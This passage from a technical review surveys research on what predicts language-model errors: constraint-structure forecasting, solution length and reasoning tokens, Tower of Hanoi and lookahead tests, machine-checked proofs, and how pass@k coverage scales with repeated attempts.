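A bias toward one answer may also matter. People in the scanner answered "yes" in exactly half of the trials on average, so errors caused by hard instances were easy to see. Most of the models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment answered "satisfiable" almost regardless of the formula. The accuracy of such a model depends mainly on how often its default answer is right, so any effect of hardness is difficult to detect.

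This could explain why Hazra and colleagues found an easy region on both sides of the threshold, while Zhang and colleagues found one on only one side. Hazra's formulas had at most ten variables, so a dense one contains contradictions that a model can find in a few steps. At 75 variables, most models may have failed to find them and given their default answer instead. The tasks also differed, since a model in the restaurant task had to name the dishes and got no credit for just guessing "yes".

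Wording is a less likely explanation, at least for random formulas. Zhang and colleagues translated their formulas into problems about networks and packing boxes, and most models gave the same verdict on more than 80% of the translated versions. This is only limited evidence, because a model that always answered "yes" would also give the same verdict every time. Verma's shuffled pigeonhole formulas show that layout can affect one model greatly and another hardly at all.

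*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 2-SAT formulas that lets researchers vary structure and appearance separately. A 2-SAT formula is unsatisfiable exactly when a chain of implications leads from some variable to its opposite and back. The paper's program can adjust the size of this loop, so researchers can test the effect of a longer argument separately from the effects of wording and clause order. Because 2-SAT is in P, though, these formulas cannot reproduce the exponentially long proofs of the expander family.

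### Predicting errors from constraints

*CIRCE Divines LLM Task Complexity from Constraint Structure* (Hong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for estimating a model's chance of answering a problem correctly before it attempts the problem. The method combines many structural features and learns from the model's past answers which of them go with failure, so a forecaster does not have to choose one theoretical measure of hardness.

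First, an inexpensive language model lists a problem's variables, its constraints and the question, without trying to solve it. An ordinary program turns the list into a network in which each constraint is linked to the variables it involves. The simplest version of CIRCE calculates 41 features of the problem, such as the size of the network and how many links each point has. Another version uses a graph neural network, which repeatedly combines information from neighbouring points, so its output reflects how the constraints are connected. Finally, a statistical model converts these descriptions into a probability of success.

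Hong and colleagues tested the method on four language models, including GPT-6 Luna, and seven sets of problems in logic, mathematics and planning. Each set had 200 problems, and each model attempted every problem ten times. For each model and set, the researchers fitted the predictor to about 160 problems and tested it on the rest, rotating the problems until each had been used for testing.

The main measure of ranking, AUROC, is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The best earlier method, which uses a language model's ratings of a problem's demands, averaged 0.691. The graph neural network averaged 0.727 with random settings and 0.730 after training on other problems without answers. A second measure, log loss, penalises confident mistakes. It was 0.465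 for the best earlier method, 0.423 for the network with random settings and 0.421 for the trained network.

The trained version did best on a set of optimisation problems that includes knapsacks, averaging 0.81 across the four models. It averaged only 0.65 on the satisfiability puzzles from SATBench. For three of the four models, nearly all attempts at those puzzles had the same outcome, which left little variation to predict.

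The simple features miss the difference in difficulty between one pair of problems. Both give the same six clues about the finishing order of seven golfers, including the clue that Amy finished last. One problem asks who finished last, and the other asks who finished second to last. Forty of the 41 features are identical. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest of the four models, answered the first question correctly in all ten attempts and the second in none. The graph neural network predicted an 80% chance of a correct answer to the first and 28% to the second, because the first question connects directly to a clue that answers it. The version with 41 features predicted 37% and 50%, wrongly rating the second question as easier.

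These two problems have the same clues, so measures of density, solver conflicts or proof length for the clues alone could not tell them apart. The work a model has to do depends on how the question relates to the clues.

CIRCE does not hold size or appearance fixed, and some of its features are counts of variables and constraints, so it cannot show that computational hardness causes errors. It also needs a record of the model's successes and failures on similar problems, and Hong and colleagues have not yet tested whether a predictor fitted to one model or type of problem works on another. Finally, it only works on problems whose constraints are written down. It could make a forecast for the workshop's timetable once someone had listed the rules, but not for an agent that first had to find out that the materials for job A would arrive late.

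## Solution length, reasoning tokens and accuracy

CIRCE needs dozens of features and a record of a model's past answers. A much simpler forecast uses only the number of steps in the shortest correct solution. If each step carries some risk of a mistake, longer solutions should fail more often, and a short calculation gives the failure rate.

### A constant chance of error

Suppose a solution takes $n$ steps and an agent gets each step wrong with probability $\epsilon$. If errors are independent and a single one ruins the result, then

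$$\text{reliability} = (1-\epsilon)^n \approx e^{-\epsilon n}$$

An agent that makes one error per 1,000 steps completes 100 steps about 90% of the time, 1,000 steps about 37%, and 10,000 steps about 0.0045%. Doubling the length squares the probability of success, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time at one length should succeed 81% of the time at twice that length and 66% at four times. To complete 10,000 steps 99% of the time, an agent could make only about one error per million steps.

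Success falls more slowly than the formula predicts if some problems cause fewer errors per step than others. Suppose half of all problems cause no errors and the other half cause two per 1,000 steps. The average is still one in 1,000, but the agent solves about half of the problems that take 10,000 steps. Success falls faster than the formula predicts if steps get harder as the solution gets longer. If the error rate per step is proportional to the solution's length, a 90% success rate drops to 66% at twice the length and 19% at four times.

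The success rate also depends on whether the agent checks its work. If it notices 99% of its errors and redoes those steps, only about one step in 100,000 stays wrong, and its success rate over 10,000 steps rises to about 90%. The success rate still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but 100 times more slowly.

An agent can keep its accuracy from falling on longer tasks by checking each step more times. If each check catches 90% of the errors that earlier checks missed, one extra check per step offsets a tenfold increase in the number of steps, $n$. Total work then grows in proportion to $n \log n$ while reliability stays the same. This requires checks that miss different errors, and an agent that rereads its own work may miss the same error every time.

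### The laws of reasoning

*When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes two laws for an ideal reasoning model. A question's complexity $\kappa$ is the smallest number of elementary steps, on a fixed simple computer, in any solution that a checker would accept. An impossible question has infinite complexity. Under the compute law, the number of reasoning tokens grows in proportion to $\kappa$. Under the accuracy law, accuracy equals $e^{-\lambda\kappa}$, where $\lambda$ is a constant that depends on the model.

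Testing these laws directly would require knowing $\kappa$, which is usually infeasible to calculate because one has to rule out every shorter solution. Zhang, Sun and colleagues instead test two properties that together imply the laws. The first, monotonicity, means that a more complex question never gets fewer tokens or a higher accuracy. The second, compositionality, means that when a prompt contains two unrelated questions, their token counts should add and their accuracies should multiply. For example, a model with accuracies of 80% and 70% on the separate questions should answer both correctly 56% of the time.

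An example shows why these properties make tokens proportional to steps. Suppose a two-step question takes 100 tokens. Three unrelated questions of this kind take 300 tokens and six steps. Two unrelated three-step questions also take six steps, so by monotonicity they must also take 300 tokens. Each three-step question therefore takes 150 tokens, or 50 per step, the same rate as the two-step question.

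To test monotonicity, the researchers wrote 40 questions that apply the same operation repeatedly, such as updating a matrix or following directions through a grid of letters. Each question had 30 versions, requiring one to 30 repetitions. Eleven models answered every version eight times. For ten of them, the rank correlation between the number of repetitions and the average number of tokens was at least 0.967. It was 0.875 for the smallest DeepSeek model, which sometimes wrote no reasoning on programming questions. Accuracy fell as the number of repetitions rose, with correlations between −0.87 and −0.98.

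A rank correlation measures only how consistently two quantities rise or fall together. A rising straight line and a steep rising curve would both score 1, so these results support a monotonic relationship but don't show that tokens grow in proportion to steps or that accuracy falls exponentially.

The models did much worse on compositionality. The researchers paired 500 mathematics problems from different subjects, such as algebra and geometry, and had the models answer each pair together. On average, the token count for a pair differed from the total for its two problems by 32% to 53% of that total. For the logarithm of accuracy, the difference was 49% to 237%, though some of this must be noise, since each accuracy comes from only eight answers. In a separate example, DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 1,197 tokens on a squaring question but 817 on a longer question that included it, and it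 answered the longer one correctly more often.

Training can bring models closer to the compute law. Zhang, Sun and colleagues collected correct solutions from a stronger model, chose those whose lengths came closest to adding up, and trained four small models on them. Average accuracy on six tests rose by 3.2 to 5.0 percentage points. Training on randomly chosen correct solutions from the stronger model raised it by only 1.7 to 3.0 points.

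The strong link between steps and tokens contrasts with Verma's experiments, where models did not write more tokens for formulas that needed longer proofs. One likely reason is that the repeated-operation questions state exactly what to do at each step, while a model given a formula has to find the proof itself.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

An earlier paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), started a public argument about whether reasoning models can handle long solutions. It compared reasoning models with similar models that do not write long chains of thought, using four kinds of puzzle that were made harder by adding pieces. On the easiest versions, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest versions.

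One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs, this takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so a constant error rate per move can look like a sudden collapse in accuracy. At one error per 1,000 moves, an agent would succeed 77% of the time with eight discs, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve.

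In *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected that some of the puzzles had no solution and that others required more output than the models could produce. He also argued that solution length is a poor predictor of difficulty. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Thinking AI isn't so smart after all, Apple study finds*, Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's o3 easily solved the 15-disc puzzle when he repeated the test but asked for a program that would generate the moves.

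Listing the moves for a 15-disc Tower of Hanoi takes 32,767 steps, but a program of a few lines can generate the moves for any number of discs. So the length of the shortest solution depends on what kind of answer is allowed, just as proof length depends on the proof system. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* makes the related criticism that such puzzles mostly test bookkeeping, because their solutions repeat a fixed pattern.

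The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that the collapse to zero accuracy on the Hanoi test was not a permanent limit on how long a correct AI solution can be. However, Lean rejects any invalid step, so Alpöge and Claude could find and repair errors as they worked. The models had no such help in the Hanoi test.

A short solution can also be hard to find. *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that separated them, such as "the train has a yellow car". The answer is a single line of code, but the number of possible rules grows quickly with their length. With 20 possible conditions, there would be 20 rules with one condition and 15,504 with five. Accuracy fell across the 20 levels of difficulty, and extra reasoning helped less at the harder levels. The levels differ in rule length, the number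 of trains and the kinds of logic involved, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of length.

### Lookahead

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed to avoid the problems with the Hanoi puzzle. A model receives a shuffled list of one-way links between numbered points and must find a route from one point to another. The answer is never exponentially long, and every puzzle has a solution.

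The number of links in the route can overstate how hard it is to choose the first step. If only one link leaves the starting point, the first step is obvious, however far away the goal is. Rameshkumar and colleagues therefore use a measure called lookahead, which is the number of rounds a search from the starting point needs to determine which first step leads to the goal. In each round, the search moves one link further along every branch.

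Suppose links lead from point 5 to points 3 and 4, from 3 to 6, and from 4 to 1, and the goal is 6. The first round reaches 3 and 4, but doesn't show which of them leads to 6. The second round reaches 6 through 3, so the lookahead is 2.

An older test of the same kind had an average lookahead of at most about 1.8, even in its hardest category. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini scored 96% and 99% on it. The new test has lookaheads from 2 to 800 and 2 to 16 branches at the start. Accuracy dropped abruptly at lookaheads of about 100 to 200, or at shorter lookaheads with more branches, and then fell to zero. The larger o3 model scored 10% with two branches at lookaheads of 300 and 512, and zero with more branches, but the researchers could afford to test it on only a few puzzles.

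R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their output limits, so those limits do not explain these failures. Both models also tended to write less as the lookahead increased, contrary to the compute law.

Rameshkumar and colleagues also tested simple chains, in which every point has only one link to follow. The models did better on these than on puzzles with two branches, but they still failed when the chains were long enough. When the links were listed in the order of the route, every model was nearly perfect. The number of steps was the same whether or not the links were shuffled, so length alone cannot have caused the errors. The models seem to have had trouble finding the next link in a shuffled list. That list gets longer as the chain does, so the risk of error at each step probably rises too, which would explain why accuracy fell more abruptly than the constant-error formula predicts.

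The researchers read R1's written reasoning in 20 cases where it wrongly reported that no route existed. In 15 of them, it overlooked a link partway along the route, and in the other five, it missed one of the links at the start. After the mistake, it reasoned correctly along the wrong branch. One uncorrected mistake was enough to make the answer wrong, as the formula assumes.

The same puzzles were harder when stated in words. The researchers turned each link into a rule such as "if someone is a cat, then they are a mammal" and asked only for the next step in a proof. At lookaheads of about 16 to 32, the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed to roughly the level of random guessing, which is one half with two branches and one quarter with four.

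Most practical questions may not reach the lengths at which the models failed. In a large database of facts from Wikidata, 99% of pairs of points have a lookahead of 100 or less. Mathematical proofs are longer relative to what the models could manage. In one collection of proofs, the median length was 16 lines and a quarter had more than 32. This comparison is rough because a line of a proof and a round of search are different units. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the lengths at which they failed are weak evidence about current models.

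### How much reasoning is enough?

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) measure a question's difficulty by how much reasoning a particular model needs before it can first give the right answer. They split the model's chain of thought into steps at the line breaks, then interrupt the model after each step and make it answer immediately. The difficulty is the number of steps before the first correct answer, or zero if the model can answer correctly without reasoning.

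Most of the experiments used models that interpret images, but the researchers also tested two models on text, using AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The last column of the table shows how accurate the models would have been if they had stopped at their first correct answer.

| Model and test | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Stopping at first correct answer |
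|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |

On a third of the AIME problems, Qwen3 would have given the right answer if stopped earlier but ended with a wrong one. Its full chains of thought averaged 372.5 steps, compared with 29.9 when stopped at the first correct answer. Total length is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a question requires.

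No one can use this stopping rule in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer. It also counts a question as solved if any one of many forced answers is correct, so some of the gain could come from lucky guesses. Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck is not the main cause, because in the image tests, models abandoned correct answers more often on open questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely, than on multiple-choice questions.

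A simple stopping rule that does not require knowing the correct answer gave no such gain. In the image tests, stopping a model once its answer had stayed the same for five steps in a row cut the average length from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. The share of questions on which models reached a correct answer and then lost it rose from 10.1% to 18.4%.

Few of these reversals came from arithmetic errors. Another language model classified 4,842 of them and attributed most to faulty logic or misreading the image. In one case, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web. It then changed its answer to herring, even though it wrote in its explanation that herring would increase.

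The constant-error formula assumes that no errors can occur after the last necessary step and that a mistake is permanent. But these models kept reasoning after they had reached the answer, which risked new errors, and they sometimes corrected a wrong answer. Their reliability therefore depends on when they stop as well as on how many steps the problem needs.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A model can guess a final answer, but it is very unlikely to guess a long proof. Researchers can also measure a proof's length. Long proofs used to be hard to grade because they often have several valid forms. *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (2022) found that accuracy dropped once proofs had more than one or two steps, but warned that its scoring might exaggerate the drop by rejecting valid alternatives. Proof checkers such as Lean avoid this problem by accepting any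 valid proof.

In *RLMEval*, Poiroux, Bosselut and Kunčak (2025) tested provers on 613 theorems from six projects that translate research mathematics into Lean. The best small prover solved 10.3% of the theorems when given an informal proof to follow and 128 attempts. The best success rate was highest (32.1%) in the project with the shortest proofs, which averaged 8.8 lines, and lowest (2.7%) in the project with the longest, which averaged 27. However, there were only six projects, and they also differed in subject and style.

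The individual proofs give better evidence. The proofs that models completed averaged 2.5 to 6 lines, depending on the model, while the human proofs in the whole collection averaged 16.6 lines. Nearly all of the models' proofs were longer than the human proof of the same theorem, so the theorems they solved must have had short human proofs.

A stronger test is to shorten the proof while keeping the theorem the same, by supplying lemmas (intermediate results). When Poiroux and colleagues gave their best prover the projects' minor lemmas, its success rate without an informal proof rose from 8.8% to 14.7%. *TheoremBench* (Pham, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect with classical theorems. The same prover solved 5.3% of the theorems on their own and 26.3% when it could assume the supporting results. A weaker prover solved 3.5% in both cases, so lemmas help only a system that can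 use them. Lemmas also indicate which ideas the proof needs, so some of the improvement may come from easier search rather than a shorter proof.

Pham and colleagues also report that success fell sharply from easy theorems to hard ones, but they judged difficulty partly by proof length, so the decline is not independent evidence about length. Both studies count a theorem as solved if any of 64 or 128 attempts succeeds, so their figures are higher than the models' success rates on a single attempt.

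Translating a proof removes most of the search for one, because the model already has a complete proof. *ITPEVAL* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) asked models to translate proof files between four proof checkers, with one attempt at each. GPT-5.5 did best, with 10.5% of its translations passing. Across all models, the success rate roughly halved with each doubling of the original file's length. The median length was 1,978 characters for successful translations and 3,992 for failed ones.

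A success rate that halves with each doubling of length declines much more slowly than the constant-error formula predicts. If a model succeeded 20% of the time at one length, halving would give 10% at twice the length and 5% at four times, while a constant error rate would give 4% and 0.16%. The regression that Wu and colleagues fitted to proof translations suggests an even slower decline. If it uses natural logarithms, its coefficient of −0.54 means that each doubling of length reduces the odds of success by about 31%. A mixture of easy and hard files could produce such a slow decline.

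The longest files were also hard to translate because they came from established mathematical libraries and relied on definitions that often have no exact equivalent in another checker. GPT-5.5 translated 29.7% of the self-contained files but only 5.2% of the library files. Library files contained 21 lemmas on average, and a translation passed only if every lemma did.

### Checking a proof and writing one

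Length seems to matter much less when a model only has to check a proof. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs*, a proof's length barely affected accuracy at checking, but accuracy at writing fell as proofs got longer. A checker can test each line against the earlier lines it depends on, while a writer also has to choose lines that lead towards the conclusion.

Rameshkumar and colleagues found that models' accuracy at checking proofs did drop abruptly for longer proofs. They changed one detail in a published proof, such as the direction of an inequality, and asked models to find the faulty line. The proofs were written in ordinary mathematical prose, which leaves out steps, and the models sometimes reported errors in unaltered proofs. A longer proof gives more opportunities for such false alarms. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*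 uses proofs in a simple formal language that makes every step explicit, so a model has less to fill in.

In the formal proofs, models often wrote a faulty step but rejected the same step when given it on its own. Having a model check every step separately could therefore lower the error rate and slow the decline in accuracy with length.

### When the length is known in advance

These studies measure proof length from solutions that someone had already found, which give only an upper limit on the shortest possible length. On the 127 problems that one prover solved in Pham and colleagues' experiment, its shortest proof was typically about a fifth as long as the reference proof. Problems that nobody has solved have no measured length, so the comparison excludes them. A correlation between length and failure among solved problems can help explain past results, but it can't be used to find the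 length of an undiscovered proof.

Length is more useful when the method is known and only the execution is uncertain. Suppose an agent solves the seven-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 127 moves, 88% of the time. That implies about one error per 1,000 moves, so a forecaster could predict a 36% success rate with ten discs. The prediction would be too low if the agent started checking its moves, and too high if it lost track of the discs more often as the list of moves grew.

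## Repeated attempts and the scaling of reasoning compute

The length of a solution is little help when an agent still has to find one. Researchers can measure the work of finding it by giving the agent many attempts and counting its successes. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

and the first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average. When $p$ is 1%, that is 100 attempts, but a 95% chance of success takes about 300. If every attempt takes $t$ steps, the expected work is $t/p$, which is Achille and Soatto's search cost for an agent that restarts every $t$ steps.

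### Ten thousand attempts per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each of several hundred mathematics and programming problems. They measured coverage (also called pass@k), the share of problems a model solves at least once.

Putting a model's observed success rate into the coverage formula gives estimates that are too low on average when the number of attempts is limited. Suppose a model succeeds in two of ten attempts and we want its chance of at least one success in three. With $p = 0.2$, the formula $1 - (1 - p)^3$ gives 48.8%. Brown and colleagues instead calculated the chance that a random selection of the recorded attempts would include a success. For three of these ten attempts, that chance is $1 - \binom{8}{3}/\binom{10}{3}$, or 53.3%.

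Weak models gained most from extra attempts. The very small Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of MATH benchmark problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Repetition could also save money. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6%, while one attempt with GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24%.

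More attempts did not always help. The Pythia models solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each, which is too few to tell an impossible problem from one that a model would solve once in 100,000 attempts.

For most models and benchmarks, coverage roughly followed the curve $\exp(-ak^{-b})$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Once failures are rare, the share of unsolved problems therefore falls as a power law, $k^{-b}$.

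### Why a benchmark improves so slowly

A power law is surprising here, because the chance of failing every attempt at a single problem, $(1-p)^k$, falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to the mix of problems. After $k$ attempts, most of the remaining failures come from problems with $p$ below about $1/k$, so the curve for the whole benchmark depends on how many such problems it contains.

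Suppose that near zero, the density of problems with success probability $p$ is $Cp^{b-1}$. For small $p$, $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-kp}$, so the average failure rate is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\, C p^{b-1}\, dp \;\approx\; C\int_0^\infty e^{-kp}\, p^{b-1}\, dp \;=\; C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

The last step substitutes $u = kp$, which moves $k$ outside the integral and leaves a constant, $\Gamma(b)$.

The table compares two invented benchmarks. In one, every problem has a $p$ of 10%. In the other, $b$ is 0.3, so about half of the problems have a $p$ below 10%, a quarter below 1% and an eighth below 0.1%.

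| Attempts per problem | Unsolved, equal problems | Unsolved, mixed problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 77% |
| 10 | 35% | 44% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 23% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 11% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 5.7% |

On the mixed benchmark, halving the failures takes about ten times as many attempts ($2^{1/0.3} \approx 10$), and cutting them to a tenth takes more than 2,000 times as many.

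Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a benchmark can follow a power law only if its density has this shape near zero. For seven Pythia models on 128 MATH problems, their fitted values of $b$ rose from 0.194 for the smallest model to 0.370 for the largest. On the largest model's fitted curve, coverage is about 1.6% with one attempt, 47% with 100 and 87% with 10,000. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) studies how training changes how common very hard problems are, using a linear model simple enough to solve mathematically.

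*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that a power law is not inevitable, because failures fall faster than any power of $k$ if very hard problems are scarce enough. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because benchmark designers deliberately include a spread of difficulties, and partly because researchers pay more attention to striking patterns. The exponent therefore depends on the selection of problems as well as the model. To get around this dependence, *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) estimates a difficulty for each question, so that its predictions can carry over to other sets of questions.

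Repeated attempts can achieve little on hard problems. In *CurveShift* (2026), older models solved 3.8% of hard problems per attempt and only 7.0% within ten attempts. If every problem had had the same 3.8% chance of being solved on each attempt, ten attempts would have solved about 32%. Newer models solved 27.6% in a single attempt, about four times the share that older models solved in ten.

### Recognising the right answer

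A problem counts toward coverage if any attempt is correct, even if nobody can tell which one. A proof checker can pick out a single valid proof among thousands of attempts. Without a checker, a common method is to take a vote and choose the most frequent answer, which may be wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to select that wrong answer.

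Brown and colleagues measured this gap on MATH with the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They selected answers by voting, scoring them with another model, and combining the two. The biggest improvement in accuracy with any of these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Going from 8 to 16 attempts raised coverage from 60.32% to 68.93%, but accuracy after selection rose only from 37.87% to 37.99%.

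A checker that could follow the reasoning should make better selection possible, at least for arithmetic word problems. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that had led to correct answers on such problems and found valid reasoning in over 90%, even when the model rarely solved the problem.

Even if a checker rarely makes mistakes, most of the solutions it accepts can be wrong when correct ones are rare. Suppose it accepts every correct solution and 1% of wrong ones. If only one attempt in 1,000 is correct, about ten wrong solutions pass for every correct one, and the first solution to pass is wrong 91% of the time. Further attempts don't change that proportion. Software tests also make mistakes. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution. Tests can also reject correct solutions. In the programming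 contests, 35 of 122 problems had supposedly correct solutions that failed.

### Solving once and solving every time

With more attempts, the chance of at least one success rises, while the chance that all of them succeed, $p^k$, falls. If $p$ is 20%, ten attempts include at least one success 89% of the time, but all ten succeed in only about one in ten million batches.

*CUA-SWE* (2026) reports how AI agents performed over repeated attempts at visual software engineering tasks. Of the 29 game tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 11 on the first attempt and 18 at least once in three attempts. It solved ten (34.5%) in all three, compared with 3.4% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra's chance of success had been 38% on every task, matching its first-attempt rate, it would on average have solved only one or two in all three attempts. Most of its successes came from tasks it could solve consistently. However,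 three attempts per task are too few to distinguish an 80% chance of success from a 99% chance.

A system with a low $p$ can be reliable if it can retry and has a perfect checker, because it delivers only an answer that passes. This works for the workshop's planner, who can discard bad timetables on paper. But an agent whose failed attempts have lasting effects, such as spoiling the materials for job A, needs a high $p$ on the first attempt.

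### Longer chains, votes or fresh attempts

An agent with more compute can write one longer chain of thought or make several attempts in parallel. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compares such strategies on eight open models, using more than 30 billion generated tokens and problems from the AIME mathematics competition and the GPQA science questions. For problems on which a model produced both short and long chains, the paper calculates the accuracy of each kind. The table shows the results for five of the models.

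| Model | Easy, short chain | Easy, long chain | Hard, short chain | Hard, long chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 72% | 61% | 48% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 85% | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 63% | 22% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 47% | 22% | 12% | 6% |

Short chains were more accurate on easy problems for every model. On hard problems, long chains were clearly better for Qwen3-32B and slightly better for GPT-OSS-120B. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how developers trained them. But these are correlations, and a model may write a long chain because it is stuck.

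They also tested a rule that runs eight attempts and keeps the answer from the first to finish. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.7% with this rule and 83.3% with a vote among all eight attempts, a difference of one problem. Qwen3-32B scored 40% with the rule and 90% with the vote. Beam search extends several promising partial answers at once, and keeping more of them either made no difference or lowered accuracy.

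They recommend a vote over many attempts when computation is plentiful. When it is scarce, they recommend a single ordinary attempt for models that benefit from long chains, and the first answer to finish for other models. The experiment used only eight attempts per question, so it can't show how large a vote should be. In Brown and colleagues' data, voting stopped improving at about 100 attempts.

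Reasoning compute can also be used to revise an answer. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) asked models for research-level proofs in theoretical computer science and compared ten fresh attempts with one attempt revised over ten rounds of feedback. Revision was more productive for some models. Fresh starts still helped, as five such revision runs raised the coverage of one configuration, Sol max, from 18.8% to 23.6%. More reasoning per attempt did not always lead to more solutions. With ten attempts per problem, the model Fable 5 solved 58 problems at its "high" effort setting but 45 at "xhigh", which used 62,000 tokens per attempt instead of 46,000.

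*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) describes similarly mixed results in earlier work. Long chains of reasoning can beat many short ones on problems designed to require them, but models may explore less when they continue an existing line of thought.

Independent attempts may also repeat each other's mistakes. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) tested DART, a method that deliberately explores alternative steps. DART solved more problems than independent sampling with the same number of completed chains. Part of this advantage comes from the definition of the hardest group, which consisted of the problems that independent sampling had failed to solve. Still, $1/p$ measures the work needed to search by independent attempts, and the same model may find an answer with less work if it searches differently.

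### What reinforcement learning improves

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that reach a correct answer. This training can reduce the search compute $t/p$ by raising $p$ for chains of the same length. It can also teach a model to use longer chains effectively, so that a larger $t$ brings a much higher $p$.

In early reasoning models, training improved accuracy somewhat at the same answer length, but most of the gain came from letting the model use reasoning chains about 30 times as long. In OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, about 100 times as much computation per answer raised accuracy on AIME from roughly 20% to 80%, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by 16. About 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from roughly 33% to 66%, which multiplies the odds by four. At those rates, increasing training tenfold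 has about the same effect as tripling the computation per answer. OpenAI's next model, o3, fits this pattern, since it had about ten times as much of this training, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it.

The chains also grew during training, so part of the gain shown in the charts as due to training came from length. The evidence covers a few benchmarks and models from 2024 and 2025. The division between training and length still matters for cost, because a developer pays for training once but pays for longer chains every time someone uses the model.

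Training can also raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while lowering its coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 25.5% to 45%, but expected coverage after 1,000 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 55%. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) examines such reversals in a related kind of training, in which a model learns from a teacher's assessment of the model's answers. A gain with few attempts can persist or reverse with more attempts, so a single accuracy figure can't show whether training has made hard solutions easier to find.

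### Do the curves confirm the theory?

The scaling curves are compatible with the theory of how much compute a search needs, but they don't confirm it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that failures fell exponentially on each problem, as the formula predicts. But the attempts were independent draws from the same model with the same settings, so the design of the experiment guaranteed this result. The power law for a whole benchmark shows only that some problems have a very small $p$. It doesn't explain why, and a theory unrelated to program length or information could predict the same curve.

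The records often include too few attempts per problem even to establish the shape of the curve. Suppose a model gets one attempt at each problem and solves half of them. It may have a 50% chance on every problem, or it may always solve half and never solve the others. Ten attempts per problem would give a coverage of 99.9% in the first case and 50% in the second. Testing more problems once each would not distinguish the two cases.

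Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved more generally that, for any fixed number of attempts per problem, different mixes of difficulty can produce exactly the same counts and then diverge with more attempts. They constructed two mixes that are indistinguishable with 64 attempts per problem, although failures eventually fall exponentially in one and as a power law in the other.

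They then used Brown and colleagues' 10,000-attempt records to ask what a shorter experiment could have predicted. The table shows the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts, and the range of values for that share that would be compatible with data from fewer attempts per problem, even with unlimited problems.

| Benchmark and model | Unsolved after 1,000 | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
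|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09–16.8% | 6.6–6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003–7.6% | 3.1–3.2% |
| School arithmetic, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21–0.48% | 0.21% |
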